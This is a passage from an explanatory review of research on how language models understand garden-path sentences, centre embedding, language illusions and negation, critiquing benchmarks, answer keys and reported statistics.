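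People did badly on all seven target constructions. Six of them had yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, and people scored below 42% on each of those six. They were evidently drawn to the wrong answer, although late answers also lowered the scores. The models saw the whole sentence and the question together with no time limit, so a model outscoring people means little.

The table gives percentages of correct answers. Its last column shows how much lower accuracy was on the target than on the control, in percentage points, averaged over all 31 models with thinking off or at low effort.

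| Construction | People, target | GPT-5 low effort, target | GPT-5 low effort, control | GPT-5 high effort, target | Average drop, 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 | 3 |
| NP/VP | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 | 12 |
| NP/S | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 | 2 |
| Reduced relative | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 | 21 |
| Depth charge | 28.0 | 83 | 94 | 82 | 11 |
| Double centre embedding | 32.3 | 98 | 95 | 98 | 17 |
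| Interference | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 3 |

At low effort, GPT-5 got about 53% of the garden-path targets and 35% of their controls wrong, so the garden paths can account for only about 18 percentage points of the error. Nearly all of those points come from NP/VP sentences and reduced relatives.

### When the question is the problem

On NP/Z sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", 13 of the 31 models, including several strong ones, did worse on the controls than on the targets, and three did equally well on both. OpenAI's o3 scored 49% on targets and 37% on controls, and GPT-4.1 scored 40% and 27%. People did almost as badly on the controls as on the targets.

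The question "Did the man hunt the deer?" is probably the cause. In their 2025 study of the same sentences, Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily", but count "no" as right and "yes" as wrong. A model that answers "yes" may have understood the grammar and made a reasonable guess about what the man was hunting.

NP/S sentences have a similar weakness. The question after "The policeman saw the lights were off" is whether the policeman saw the lights, and he quite possibly did. The control adds "that" after "saw", which prevents the garden path but doesn't make the answer clear. GPT-5 got only 53% of these controls right.

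Reduced relatives provide the study's clearest evidence of a syntax-triggered failure. After reading "The chef hired last month worked overtime", models were asked whether the chef hired someone. GPT-5 at low effort answered 98% of the controls correctly but only 65% of the targets, and all 31 models did worse on the targets. The drop varied widely, though, from one point in the smallest Gemma model to 64 points in the largest instruction-tuned one, and o3 lost only five.

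GPT-5 lost even more on NP/VP sentences such as "The complex houses married soldiers", but this result is harder to interpret because the control changes the verb to "housed", and some of the targets are so strange ("The sharp edge the tiles") that a reader might take them for fragments.

A bias towards one answer probably explains many of the small models' scores. Llama-1B scored between 30% and 35% on all four garden paths and on interference, but 80% on depth charges. In the researchers' examples, the right answer is "no" for the first five constructions and "yes" for depth charges. A model that usually answered "yes" would produce this pattern without understanding any of the sentences. Llama-1B's scores on the controls were almost the same as on the targets, which also suggests that the grammar had little effect on its answers.

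### Verbs that settle the answer

The 2025 study included a better test of NP/Z sentences. Besides verbs like "hunted", Amouyal and colleagues used verbs whose meaning changes when they have no object, as in "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly." A boy who simply "washed" washed himself, so the answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is a definite "no". The control was "The dog barked loudly while the boy washed." These are the percentages of correct answers for four OpenAI models:

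| Model | "Hunted" type, target | "Hunted" type, control | "Washed" type, target | "Washed" type, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.7 | 15.7 | 22.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.7 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 12.1 | 38.4 | 70.8 |
| o1-preview | 68.0 | 43.6 | 91.7 | 99.2 |

With "washed", GPT-4 did 60 points worse on the target, an effect that was almost invisible in the "hunted" sentences. NP/Z garden paths can therefore cause severe misreading, but it shows up only when the question has a definite answer. The drop was under eight points in o1-preview, an early model with built-in reasoning. The 2026 study reused only the "hunted" type, so its small NP/Z differences are weak evidence of how often models misread this construction.

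People showed the same contrast. The garden path reduced their log-odds of a correct answer by 1.5 with verbs like "washed", but by only about 0.5 with verbs like "hunted", where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Replacing the deer with a less likely target, as in "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods", raised people's log-odds by about 2.1, a larger change than the garden path caused with either kind of verb. They answered questions about the rest of the sentence, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", correctly 95.4% of the time.

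The two studies also show that an absolute score means little on its own. On the same 45 "hunted" targets, GPT-4o scored 17% in the first study and 42% in the second. The prompts contained slightly different solved examples, and the version of GPT-4o may also have changed. The difference between target and control scores was much more stable. GPT-4o scored five points higher on the targets than on the controls in the first study, and the same on both in the second.

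Another way to avoid a leading question is to have the model restate the sentence. Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence in two. A correct answer for the deer sentence was "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost every model got over 90% of the controls right, and all did worse on the garden paths, which supports the view that the constructions cause real misreadings. The comparison slightly favors the controls, though, because "while" separates their two clauses and a model can copy the text on either side of it.

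The more probability a model gave to the right answer about a garden-path sentence, the more likely it was to split that sentence correctly. The average score for this prediction was about 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Traces of the rejected reading

One reason a wrong reading might persist is that a transformer computes an internal representation of each word when it reaches that word and does not revise it afterwards. The model has therefore already stored a representation of "the deer" by the time "ran" shows that the deer is not the object of "hunted".

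Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether this representation affects later text. The experiment gave 22 open models a garden-path sentence followed by the start of an unrelated one, "While the nurse washed", and measured how strongly they preferred to treat "the baby" as the object:

L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

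A garden path without a comma might simply teach the model that this writer leaves out commas. Ding therefore compared four opening sentences. Two of them used "hunted" and two used "slept", which can't take an object, and each verb appeared with and without a comma:

effect = (L after "hunted" − L after "slept", no comma) − (L after "hunted" − L after "slept", with comma)

On average, the garden path about doubled the odds of the object reading in the next sentence (an increase of 0.72 in natural log odds). That was roughly three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man actually hunted the deer. In models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, almost all of the effect disappeared when Ding replaced the stored representation of "the deer".

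These results fit Amouyal and colleagues' conjecture that models have trouble discarding a wrong interpretation. But Ding measured the wrong interpretation's influence on later text, and a model could show that influence while still answering questions about the original sentence correctly. Ding also cites Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller's finding that when small models answer comprehension questions, they hardly use the features that represent the competing readings.

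### Depth charges and language illusions

Amouyal and colleagues average depth charges with two constructions that the strongest models have mastered, so GPT-5's score of 93.7% makes depth charges look easier than they are. Across the six OpenAI models, depth charges caused the largest average drop, at 35 points. GPT-4o fell from 78% on the controls to 32% on the targets, and o3 fell from 100% to 64%.

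Conflict with common sense alone can't explain these errors. The control "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored" is as contrary to common sense as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", yet most of the OpenAI models answered such controls correctly more than 90% of the time. The difficulty probably comes from having to work through "no", "too" and "ignored" to reach an answer that seems wrong. But the control changes both the adjective and the negation, so either could contribute.

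Earlier research had suggested that models were fairly resistant to this construction. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on three kinds of sentence that people accept more readily than they should. They had 32 item sets for each:

- **Comparative illusion:** More people have been to Russia than I have.
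- **Depth charge:** No head injury is too trivial to be ignored.
- **Polarity illusion:** The hunter who no villager trusted will ever shoot a bear.

In the last sentence, "ever" needs a negative word that applies to the whole statement, but "no" applies only inside the relative clause. Hurried readers tend to overlook this.

Zhang and colleagues counted a model as tricked if it assigned lower surprisal to the illusion than to a plainly unacceptable sentence. For depth charges, the comparison sentence was "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Depth charges tricked only RoBERTa and GPT-3, and only on the surprisal of the final word. The polarity illusion tricked all four models on the surprisal of "ever", but tricked none when the measure covered the whole sentence. The researchers tentatively concluded that syntactic illusions trick models more easily than semantic ones.

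That study measured only how acceptable the models found each sentence, not how they interpreted it. The comprehension scores of GPT-4o and o3 show that a model can misunderstand a depth-charge sentence just as people do.

### What thinking changes

With high thinking effort, GPT-5's scores on the four garden paths rose to 87%, 81%, 92% and 94%, an average of 88.5%. Its average on the other three constructions hardly changed, at 93%. The large difference between garden paths and the other constructions therefore appeared mostly at low effort.

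At high effort, syntax can lower the score on reduced relatives by at most six points, because the target score is 94% and no control score can exceed 100%. For NP/VP sentences, the drop could be as large as 19 points.

The improvement on NP/Z sentences, from 32% to 87%, may have a different cause. Even at high effort, GPT-5 scored lower on the NP/Z controls than on the targets. If thinking had mainly helped it recover from an initial misreading, the controls should have remained easier. It may instead have started answering "yes" only when the sentence stated that the man hunted the deer.

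GPT-5's average over all seven constructions rose by 23.6 points, compared with 8.3 for o3 and just over 2 for o3-mini and o4-mini. In the open Qwen family, thinking raised the average by 17.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter model but lowered it by 25.7 in the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

Amouyal and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only once a model is large enough. For the smallest Qwen model, a more specific explanation is that thinking increased its bias towards "yes". Thinking lowered its scores by 28 to 51 points on the garden paths and by 46 on interference, where the right answer is typically "no", and raised its score by 41 points on depth charges, where the right answer is "yes". The researchers ran each thinking model only once per question but used eight prompts for the others, so small changes are unreliable.

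GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and published comprehension tests of these constructions do not yet seem to include frontier models released in 2026. Those models may well make fewer errors, especially in thinking mode.

### Which models resemble people

People find the target sentence harder than the control in all seven constructions. Amouyal and colleagues found that models tend to show the same difference when they are in a "sweet spot", neither too weak nor too strong. Weak models do badly on both sentences and strong models do well on both.

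On interference sentences, the Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 62% on targets and 52% on controls, the 8-billion model scored 77% and 87%, and the 14-billion model scored 91% and 87%. Only the 8-billion model showed the human pattern of scoring lower on targets than on controls. An evaluator who tests a single model could therefore find no effect either because the model interprets the construction correctly or because it can't interpret either sentence.

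To test the rule, the researchers counted a model as an exception if it lacked the human pattern when both a smaller and a larger model in its family had it. For every construction except NP/Z, at most two of the 28 eligible models were exceptions. This test is lenient because it ignores the size of the difference, so Qwen-4B counted as human-like on interference with scores of 68% and 70%. It also treats any large model that lacks the pattern as too strong. Llama-90B was classed this way on NP/Z sentences, although it got only 25% of the targets and 20% of the controls right.

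The researchers also compared the order of difficulty. They ranked the seven constructions by average accuracy on the targets, separately for people and for each model, and measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of constructions and d is the difference between a construction's rank for people and its rank for the model. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. o4-mini matched the human order best, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. NP/S changed places with depth charges, and reduced relatives changed places with interference. Four constructions were therefore each one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/336, or about 0.93.

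A random order of seven constructions would match the human order this closely only about once in 300 tries. However, 0.93 is the highest of 44 correlations, from 31 models and 13 repeat tests with more thinking, so it may partly reflect chance. In most open model families, the correlation rose with model size, whereas surprisal fits human reading times less well in larger models.

Agreement on the order of difficulty doesn't show that people and models fail for the same reason. People and o4-mini both do worst on NP/Z sentences, but the unclear question would lower both scores even if neither had misread the sentences.

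### Deeper embedding and implausible sentences

The strongest models in the 2026 study correctly answered 98% of the questions about double centre embedding. Other models did far worse on CenterBench, which has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences, each with one to six embedded clauses. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduced CenterBench to test whether models follow the structure of such sentences or guess from what usually happens.

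Half of the sentences describe plausible events and half describe implausible ones. These two have an embedding depth of 2:

- The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over.
- The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied.

To make the implausible sentences, the researchers gave each noun a verb that suited the next noun. In "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", for example, the elephant neighs and the horse trumpets. A model that matches nouns to verbs by meaning will therefore make errors on these sentences, although matching by meaning often helps with the plausible ones.

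Each noun gets six questions. The two easy ones are about what the noun's referent did and who acted on it. The medium ones are about how many entities the sentence mentions and what "the entity that was startled" did. The hard ones are about chains of cause and effect.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, then repeated the test with thinking enabled for Claude and Gemini and with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without thinking, overall accuracy fell from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6. The easy questions come closest to measuring comprehension alone. Averaging the three models gives these percentages of correct answers:

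| Depth | No thinking, plausible | No thinking, implausible | Thinking, plausible | Thinking, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 96 | 93 | 96 |
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 93 | 90 |
| 3 | 78 | 57 | 93 | 89 |
| 4 | 72 | 41 | 94 | 84 |
| 5 | 67 | 37 | 94 | 79 |
| 6 | 60 | 32 | 88 | 77 |

When models answered without thinking, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew from 2 points at depth 1 to about 30 at depth 4, then stayed near that level. Thinking removed most of the decline and much of the gap.

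Plausibility mattered far less on the medium and hard questions. On the question about the consequences of a noun's involvement, models did slightly better with implausible sentences (20.4% against 14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that models guess the consequences of familiar events instead of tracing them. But the question is also obscure. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected consequence of the dog's involvement is "none". Even at depth 1, Claude correctly answered fewer than half of the hard questions about plausible sentences, compared with 99% of the easy ones. Low scores on the hard questions are therefore weak evidence of misreading.

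The plausible and implausible sentences have the same structure but different words, which weakens the comparison. Many of the implausible verbs, such as "lane-split past" and "took food orders from", are rarer and longer, and a string like "pedaled past whistled at taxied" is harder to divide into separate verbs than "hit bumped fell over". The researchers considered using the same nouns in both versions but found it too difficult to come up with enough suitable verbs. They report a full hand check of the automatic scoring only for the plausible half, where about 1% of the scores were wrong, mostly because a correct answer was incomplete. Similar mistakes in the implausible half could have widened the gap slightly.

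### The median gap

CenterBench's headline figure is a median gap, which is 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. Madhusudan and colleagues describe it as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of depth and question type. With every depth and difficulty level weighted equally, the average gaps in the published scores are much smaller, and Claude's is the smallest of the three at 7.7 points, compared with 9.8 for Gemini and 9.1 for DeepSeek.

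The averages are lower partly because they include cases where implausible sentences were easier, but this alone can't explain the difference. For the median gap to be 26.8, at least half of Claude's 36 gaps would have to be about that large or larger, and its average gap reached that size only on easy questions at depths 4 to 6. The 26.8 figure is probably the difference between the median plausible score and the median implausible score, since the accompanying chart shows all the plausible scores beside all the implausible ones.

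The gap between two medians can be large even when most scores hardly change. Suppose a model scores 20, 20, 60, 80 and 80 on five plausible tests and 20, 20, 35, 80 and 80 on the implausible versions. The medians differ by 25 points, but the averages differ by only 5. The gap on easy questions is a better guide to how much plausibility affects comprehension.

### Reasoning traces and human readers

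The models' written reasoning sometimes shows how plausibility misled them. In one sentence, a bicycle "orbited" an ambulance and the ambulance "cycled around" a train. Asked what the bicycle did, Gemini chose "cycled around" because it made more sense. In another case, Gemini refused to name who had read a mailman his rights, although the sentence's structure identified the teacher. DeepSeek answered the same question correctly after 3,498 tokens of reasoning, and Claude after 601.

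Madhusudan and colleagues also give an example of what they call overthinking, but its answer key is questionable. They asked how many distinct entities appear in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case." They marked three as correct, while the reasoning models from all three families answered four because they counted the case. Counting it is a defensible reading of "entities" and doesn't show that the models misunderstood the sentence.

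The human comparison was only a pilot with 24 volunteers. Three people answered six questions about each of eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each of the first four depths. Accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at depths 1 to 4. Each figure comes from 18 answers about a single sentence, so accuracy may have risen at depth 4 only because that sentence was easier. The pilot can't establish whether plausibility affects people differently from models.

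### Two results on double embedding

CenterBench and the 2026 study agree more closely than their headline scores suggest. Most of CenterBench's decline occurs at greater depths, on implausible sentences or on the harder questions, and the 2026 study included none of these. On easy questions about plausible sentences at depth 2, the three CenterBench models scored 75 to 90% without thinking and 84 to 99.5% with it. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored 90% on double embedding.

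The questions in the two tests also cover different parts of the sentence. Amouyal and colleagues always asked about the innermost clause. For "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", they asked whom the student liked. The answer is in the unbroken phrase "the teacher that the student liked", so a model can succeed without working out who called whom or who sat. CenterBench has questions about every noun, including the first, whose verb comes at the end of the sentence.

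*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes, small programs for recovering a sentence's structure from a model's internal activity. In centre-embedded sentences, the probes linked subjects to their verbs more accurately in the inner clauses, where the two words are closer together. This fits the idea that questions about the innermost clause are the easiest for models to answer, although probes don't measure comprehension.

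A score of 98% shows that o3 and GPT-5 can interpret the innermost clause of a doubly embedded sentence. To show that they understand the whole sentence, an experimenter would have to ask about all three verbs and count the sentence as understood only if every answer was right.

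## Negation: when a small change should reverse the answer

Negation is common in everyday language, unlike deeply embedded clauses, which are rare outside experiments. Adding "not" to "The safe is locked" reverses the correct answer to "Is the safe locked?" and leaves every other word in place. Negation is the clearest contrast test because the edit is so small and its effect on the answer is undisputed.

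English also negates with prefixes such as "un-" and "in-". A prefix negates only the word it attaches to, while "not" can apply to a whole clause. A safe that is not locked is unlocked, so the two forms are interchangeable there. But replacing "not happy" with "unhappy" changes the meaning slightly, because a clerk who is not happy may feel nothing in particular, while an unhappy clerk feels bad.

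The part of a sentence that a negation applies to is its scope. Moving "not" can change the scope while the words stay the same:

- The clerk was not told to open the safe.
- The clerk was told not to open the safe.

"The clerk was not told to open the safe" means that nobody instructed the clerk to open it, though the clerk may still be free to do so. "The clerk was told not to open the safe" means that somebody instructed the clerk to leave it shut. A model could detect "not" in both sentences and still confuse their meanings, so tests of negation need pairs that differ only in the position of "not", as well as pairs with and without it.

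### Finding the scope

In June 2026, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether two small models could identify the scope of a negation. In "I do not call customer service often", for example, the scope is "call customer service often". Each prompt contained ten solved examples and no instructions, and the test used 1,078 sentences from a collection of reviews. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in four formats:

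| What the model had to write | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The words in the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 |
| The sentence, with brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 |
| The last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 |
| A 0 or 1 for every token | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A simple baseline scored about 56%, and only Qwen, in two of the formats, clearly did better. Qwen copied out the right words three times in four, so its zeros can't mean that it never identified a scope. It probably failed to interpret or apply the coding scheme. Anyone who had used only that format would have concluded that the model couldn't identify scope at all.

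### Repeating the original answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested larger and newer models with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models often said "Madrid", although any other city would be a good answer.

The researchers built their benchmark from six existing datasets of questions about facts, invented worlds and images. They paired each question with an otherwise identical version negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, checked whether each negated question was grammatical, had one clear meaning and negated the whole original question. It rejected 17% of the pairs, mostly because "never" added a meaning about time, which left 105,048 pairs.

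The models answered the two versions separately. Yoon and colleagues then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one:

| Model | Original question correct (%) | Same answer after negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 |
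| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 |

When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave the right kind of thing, such as another city. They were more likely to repeat the original answer when they had been more confident of it. They also often reused the same replacements. If a model tended to say "Paris" whenever a question asked what was not a capital, it was especially likely to fail on "What is not the capital of France?" This pattern appeared in 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset.

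The odd wording of the questions is a serious weakness. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a reader might reasonably take "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid". The researchers told GPT-5.6 Luna not to reject a question for being unusual. Three of them checked 240 items for grammar and meaning, but the study did not measure how people answer such questions. The 37 to 71% range is therefore good evidence that models often repeat themselves on these questions, but weaker evidence of how often they misunderstand ordinary negation.

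### How the model suppresses an answer

Yoon and colleagues also investigated what happens inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They replaced selected internal values from the negated question with those from the original question, or the reverse, and measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed. When Gemma succeeds, the process appears to run as follows:

1. In the early layers, information about "not" reaches "the capital of", the words that specify what kind of answer the question wants.
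2. In the middle layers, that information reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. It shifts the internal state there in a similar direction whatever the question is.
3. Some attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, now take less from "Spain". This weakens "Madrid".
4. Other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
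5. Certain neurons in the later layers strengthen a favourite city, such as "Paris".

Subtracting the common shift in step 2 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Resetting five attention heads and 256 neurons to their values from the original question moved Gemma's preference 35% of the way back, compared with 2% for randomly chosen components. The evidence for this account is weaker in other models, since removing the shift at the layer used for comparison barely changed the relative probabilities of the two answers in Llama and Qwen.

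On some accounts of human negation, people first think of Madrid and use it to decide what to exclude. Gemma seems to lower one answer and raise another without checking that they differ, so it can fail when the answer it raises is the excluded one. It can also fail when the suppression is too weak. When Gemma succeeded, one head's attention to words like "Spain" dropped from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it failed, the same head's attention started at 38.1% and dropped only to 17.2%.

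The researchers then artificially strengthened the suppression on 606 questions where Gemma had repeated its answer. Gemma still repeated its answer on 57.6% of them, so the intervention fixed about two in five failures. Changing only the heads left the rate at 94.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the neurons. The researchers also did not find that these heads supported the original answer more strongly in the failed cases. Weak suppression explains some failures, but why it is too weak remains unclear.

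Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without "not". The models preferred the correct answer in 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95 to 98% of pairs, adding "not" moved the odds in the right direction. In an invented example, "frog" might go from 16 times as probable as "mammal" to twice as probable. The model would still answer "frog" even though it had responded to the negation.

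Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention heads in the later layers that strengthen the familiar association again. Blocking those heads from using most of the prompt raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, although this is the best result over all the layers they tried. They think a separate process overrides the negation, whereas Yoon and colleagues think the negation process itself is too weak. Both could be true, and on either account a model can process "not" and still answer wrongly.

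### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The method takes the change that "not" already makes to the scores and enlarges it:

target = original + β × (negated − original)

Here "original" and "negated" are the model's scores for the two versions of a question. The method chooses the smallest β, from 1 up to a cap of 20, that gives another answer the same lead over the original answer that the original answer previously had over the next-highest-scoring one.

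In an invented example, "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, a lead of 4. On the negated question they score 8 and 7, so the model still outputs "Madrid". Multiplying the changes in score (−2 for "Madrid" and +1 for "Paris") by a β of about 2.67 and adding the results to the original scores gives targets of roughly 4.67 and 8.67, which put "Paris" ahead by 4. The correction would be larger if the model were more confident of "Madrid". A second part of the training penalises changes to the model's answers on questions without negation.

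The team trained Gemma 3 12B on factual questions from one dataset, PopQA. On new questions from that dataset, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. These are the results on the five other datasets, compared with more common training methods:

| Training | Answer changed (%) | Right kind of answer (%) | Answers other than the most common one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
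| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Imitate a given alternative | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Avoid the original answer | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Prefer an alternative to the original | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

ALiT is the only method that does well in all three columns. The model's average on four general tests barely changed, from 78.0% to 77.7%. The paper also reports that ALiT raised the rate of changed answers to 40.2% where the original answer was the model's favourite replacement and to 67.1% elsewhere. Both figures are too low to fit an overall rate of 85% or more, so it is hard to tell how much ALiT reduced the model's reliance on its favourite replacements.

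The evaluation also leaves open whether the model learned to handle negation or just to avoid its first answer whenever a question contains "not". The answer to "Which city, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain?" is still Madrid. Testing the model on questions like this, where "not" shouldn't change the answer, would distinguish the two possibilities.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negated question can affect a model's answer more than its logic does. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short inferences about what is possible, probable or certain. For example, after "Savir must be at the party", they asked whether it is probable that Savir will be there. Their 14,320 prompts worded such questions in several ways, with and without negation. They turned off the models' thinking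 where they could and otherwise kept it low.

They compared questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that" with questions that used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. By the answer key, the two versions mean the same. Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not", and some strong models showed much larger gaps:

| Model | Prefix (%) | "Not" (%) |
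|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 |

A score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is too low to result from guessing. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" usually means "Savir will probably be there, won't he?" Someone who thinks he will probably be there will answer "yes", which the answer key marks as wrong. Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% with the prefix to 84.5% with "not". If the key followed the everyday meaning, Sonnet would have scored about 82%.

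Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, but it can't explain all the results. "Is it not probable that Savir will be at the party?" invites a "yes" in much the same way, yet accuracy with that wording averaged 56.5%, about the same as with prefixes. Accuracy with "Does it not follow that" was far lower, at 29.2%.

To detect models that favour one answer, the researchers calculated a competence floor, which is the lower of two accuracies:

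floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct)

A model that always answered "yes" would have a floor of 0, and random guessing would give 0.5. The smallest Qwen 3 model got 54.8% of all questions right but had a floor of 0.095, because it nearly always answered "yes". Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that this bias doesn't depend on negation, because the floors look similar when they leave out the negated questions. The floors do stay similar for the weakest models, but they rise for the strongest, from 0.675 to 0.977 for Gemma 4 31B and from 0.570 to 0.870 for Opus 4.7.

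Some of the negated questions are also unclear for a reason unrelated to "not". One benchmark item follows "Savir might be at the party" with "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", and the answer is marked as "yes". But "might" leaves the probability open, so the claim that Savir will probably be there is unsupported rather than false. Asking whether a conclusion is "valid" or "invalid" avoids this problem, and Gemma 4 31B got nearly every question right with that wording.

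### An audit of ethical decisions

Hasan and colleagues also cite an audit of moral dilemmas. They say the open-source models it tested endorsed forbidden actions in 77% of cases with simple negation and 100% with compound negation. The audit's revised version, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), contains those numbers, but they don't mean what the citation suggests.

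The audit covered 16 models and 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and knows of a store that would be easy to rob. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal in four forms:

- **Affirmative:** They should rob the store.
- **Simple negation:** They should not rob the store.
- **Compound affirmative:** They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store.
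- **Compound negation:** They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store.

Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing an action if it agreed with an affirmative proposal or disagreed with a negated one. By this measure, endorsement was 24% for the affirmative form, 77% for simple negation and 100% for compound negation. These figures for "open-source models" come from four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models were judging proposals and had not been given any order or prohibition to follow.

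Converting the scores back into answers shows that the small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" about 23% of the time. They mostly answered "disagree" to both. Elkins and Chun call this negation-blindness, but a bias toward the word "disagree" would produce the same numbers. A model that always disagreed would be scored as endorsing the action 0% of the time in the affirmative form and 100% of the time in the negated form.

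The 100% figure may also have a cause other than negation. The compound negation is about saving a daughter as well as robbing a store, so a model's disagreement with it might reflect a preference for saving the daughter. Elkins and Chun caution against attributing this result to negation alone.

Two people also read 198 of the responses, in which each model had explained its decision. Of 102 responses that the automatic scoring counted as endorsements, 39 were not, and in 25 of those 39 the model opposed the action. After this correction, the estimated endorsement rate across all 16 models was 34% for the affirmative form, 26% for simple negation and 42% for compound negation. Simple negation therefore seems to have lowered endorsement slightly, if it had any effect. The automatic scoring was least reliable for the four small models.

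The prompt may have caused some of the contradictions, because it didn't specify what the model was agreeing or disagreeing with and required the decision before the explanation. A model's "disagree" might have referred to the robbery itself. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, reports that some models endorsed an action 80 to 97% of the time under negation. It converted the answers in the same way, so those figures need the same caution.

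### Telling the causes apart

Misreading the negation, preferring "yes" or "no", favouring a common answer and stumbling over unclear wording can all produce the same error rate. For yes-or-no questions, crossing a negated statement with a negated question separates the first two:

| Statement | Is the safe locked? | Is the safe unlocked? |
|---|---|---|
| The safe is locked. | Yes | No |
| The safe is not locked. | No | Yes |

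A model that ignores "not" gets the top row right and the bottom row wrong. A model that always answers "yes" gets one item right in each row. Both score 50%, so only the pattern of errors distinguishes them.

For opinion questions, the experimenter can remove "agree" and "disagree" from the answer options. The experimenter would instead have the model choose between "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store", presenting them in both orders to check for a bias towards the first option. If the model's answers about the robbery become stable, the earlier swings came from a bias towards agreeing or disagreeing, or from confusion about what the answer referred to.

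For open questions like those of Yoon and colleagues, three versions would help:

- What is not the capital of Spain?
- Name a city that is not the capital of Spain.
- Name a city other than the capital of Spain.

If a model outputs "Madrid" only when asked what is not the capital of Spain, it has trouble with the strange wording. If it also outputs "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital, the problem is probably "not" itself. If it does so even when asked for a city other than the capital, it has difficulty rejecting a strongly associated answer, however the request excludes it. People should answer the same questions, since an item they also get wrong is a poor test of a model.

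To detect a favourite answer, the experimenter would first find the model's most common replacement on a separate set of questions. If that is "Paris", the test should include some questions that exclude Paris and others that exclude cities the model is equally confident about. More errors on the Paris questions would suggest that the model favours Paris, because confidence and wording would be the same in both groups.

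## Does sentence structure change reasoning accuracy?

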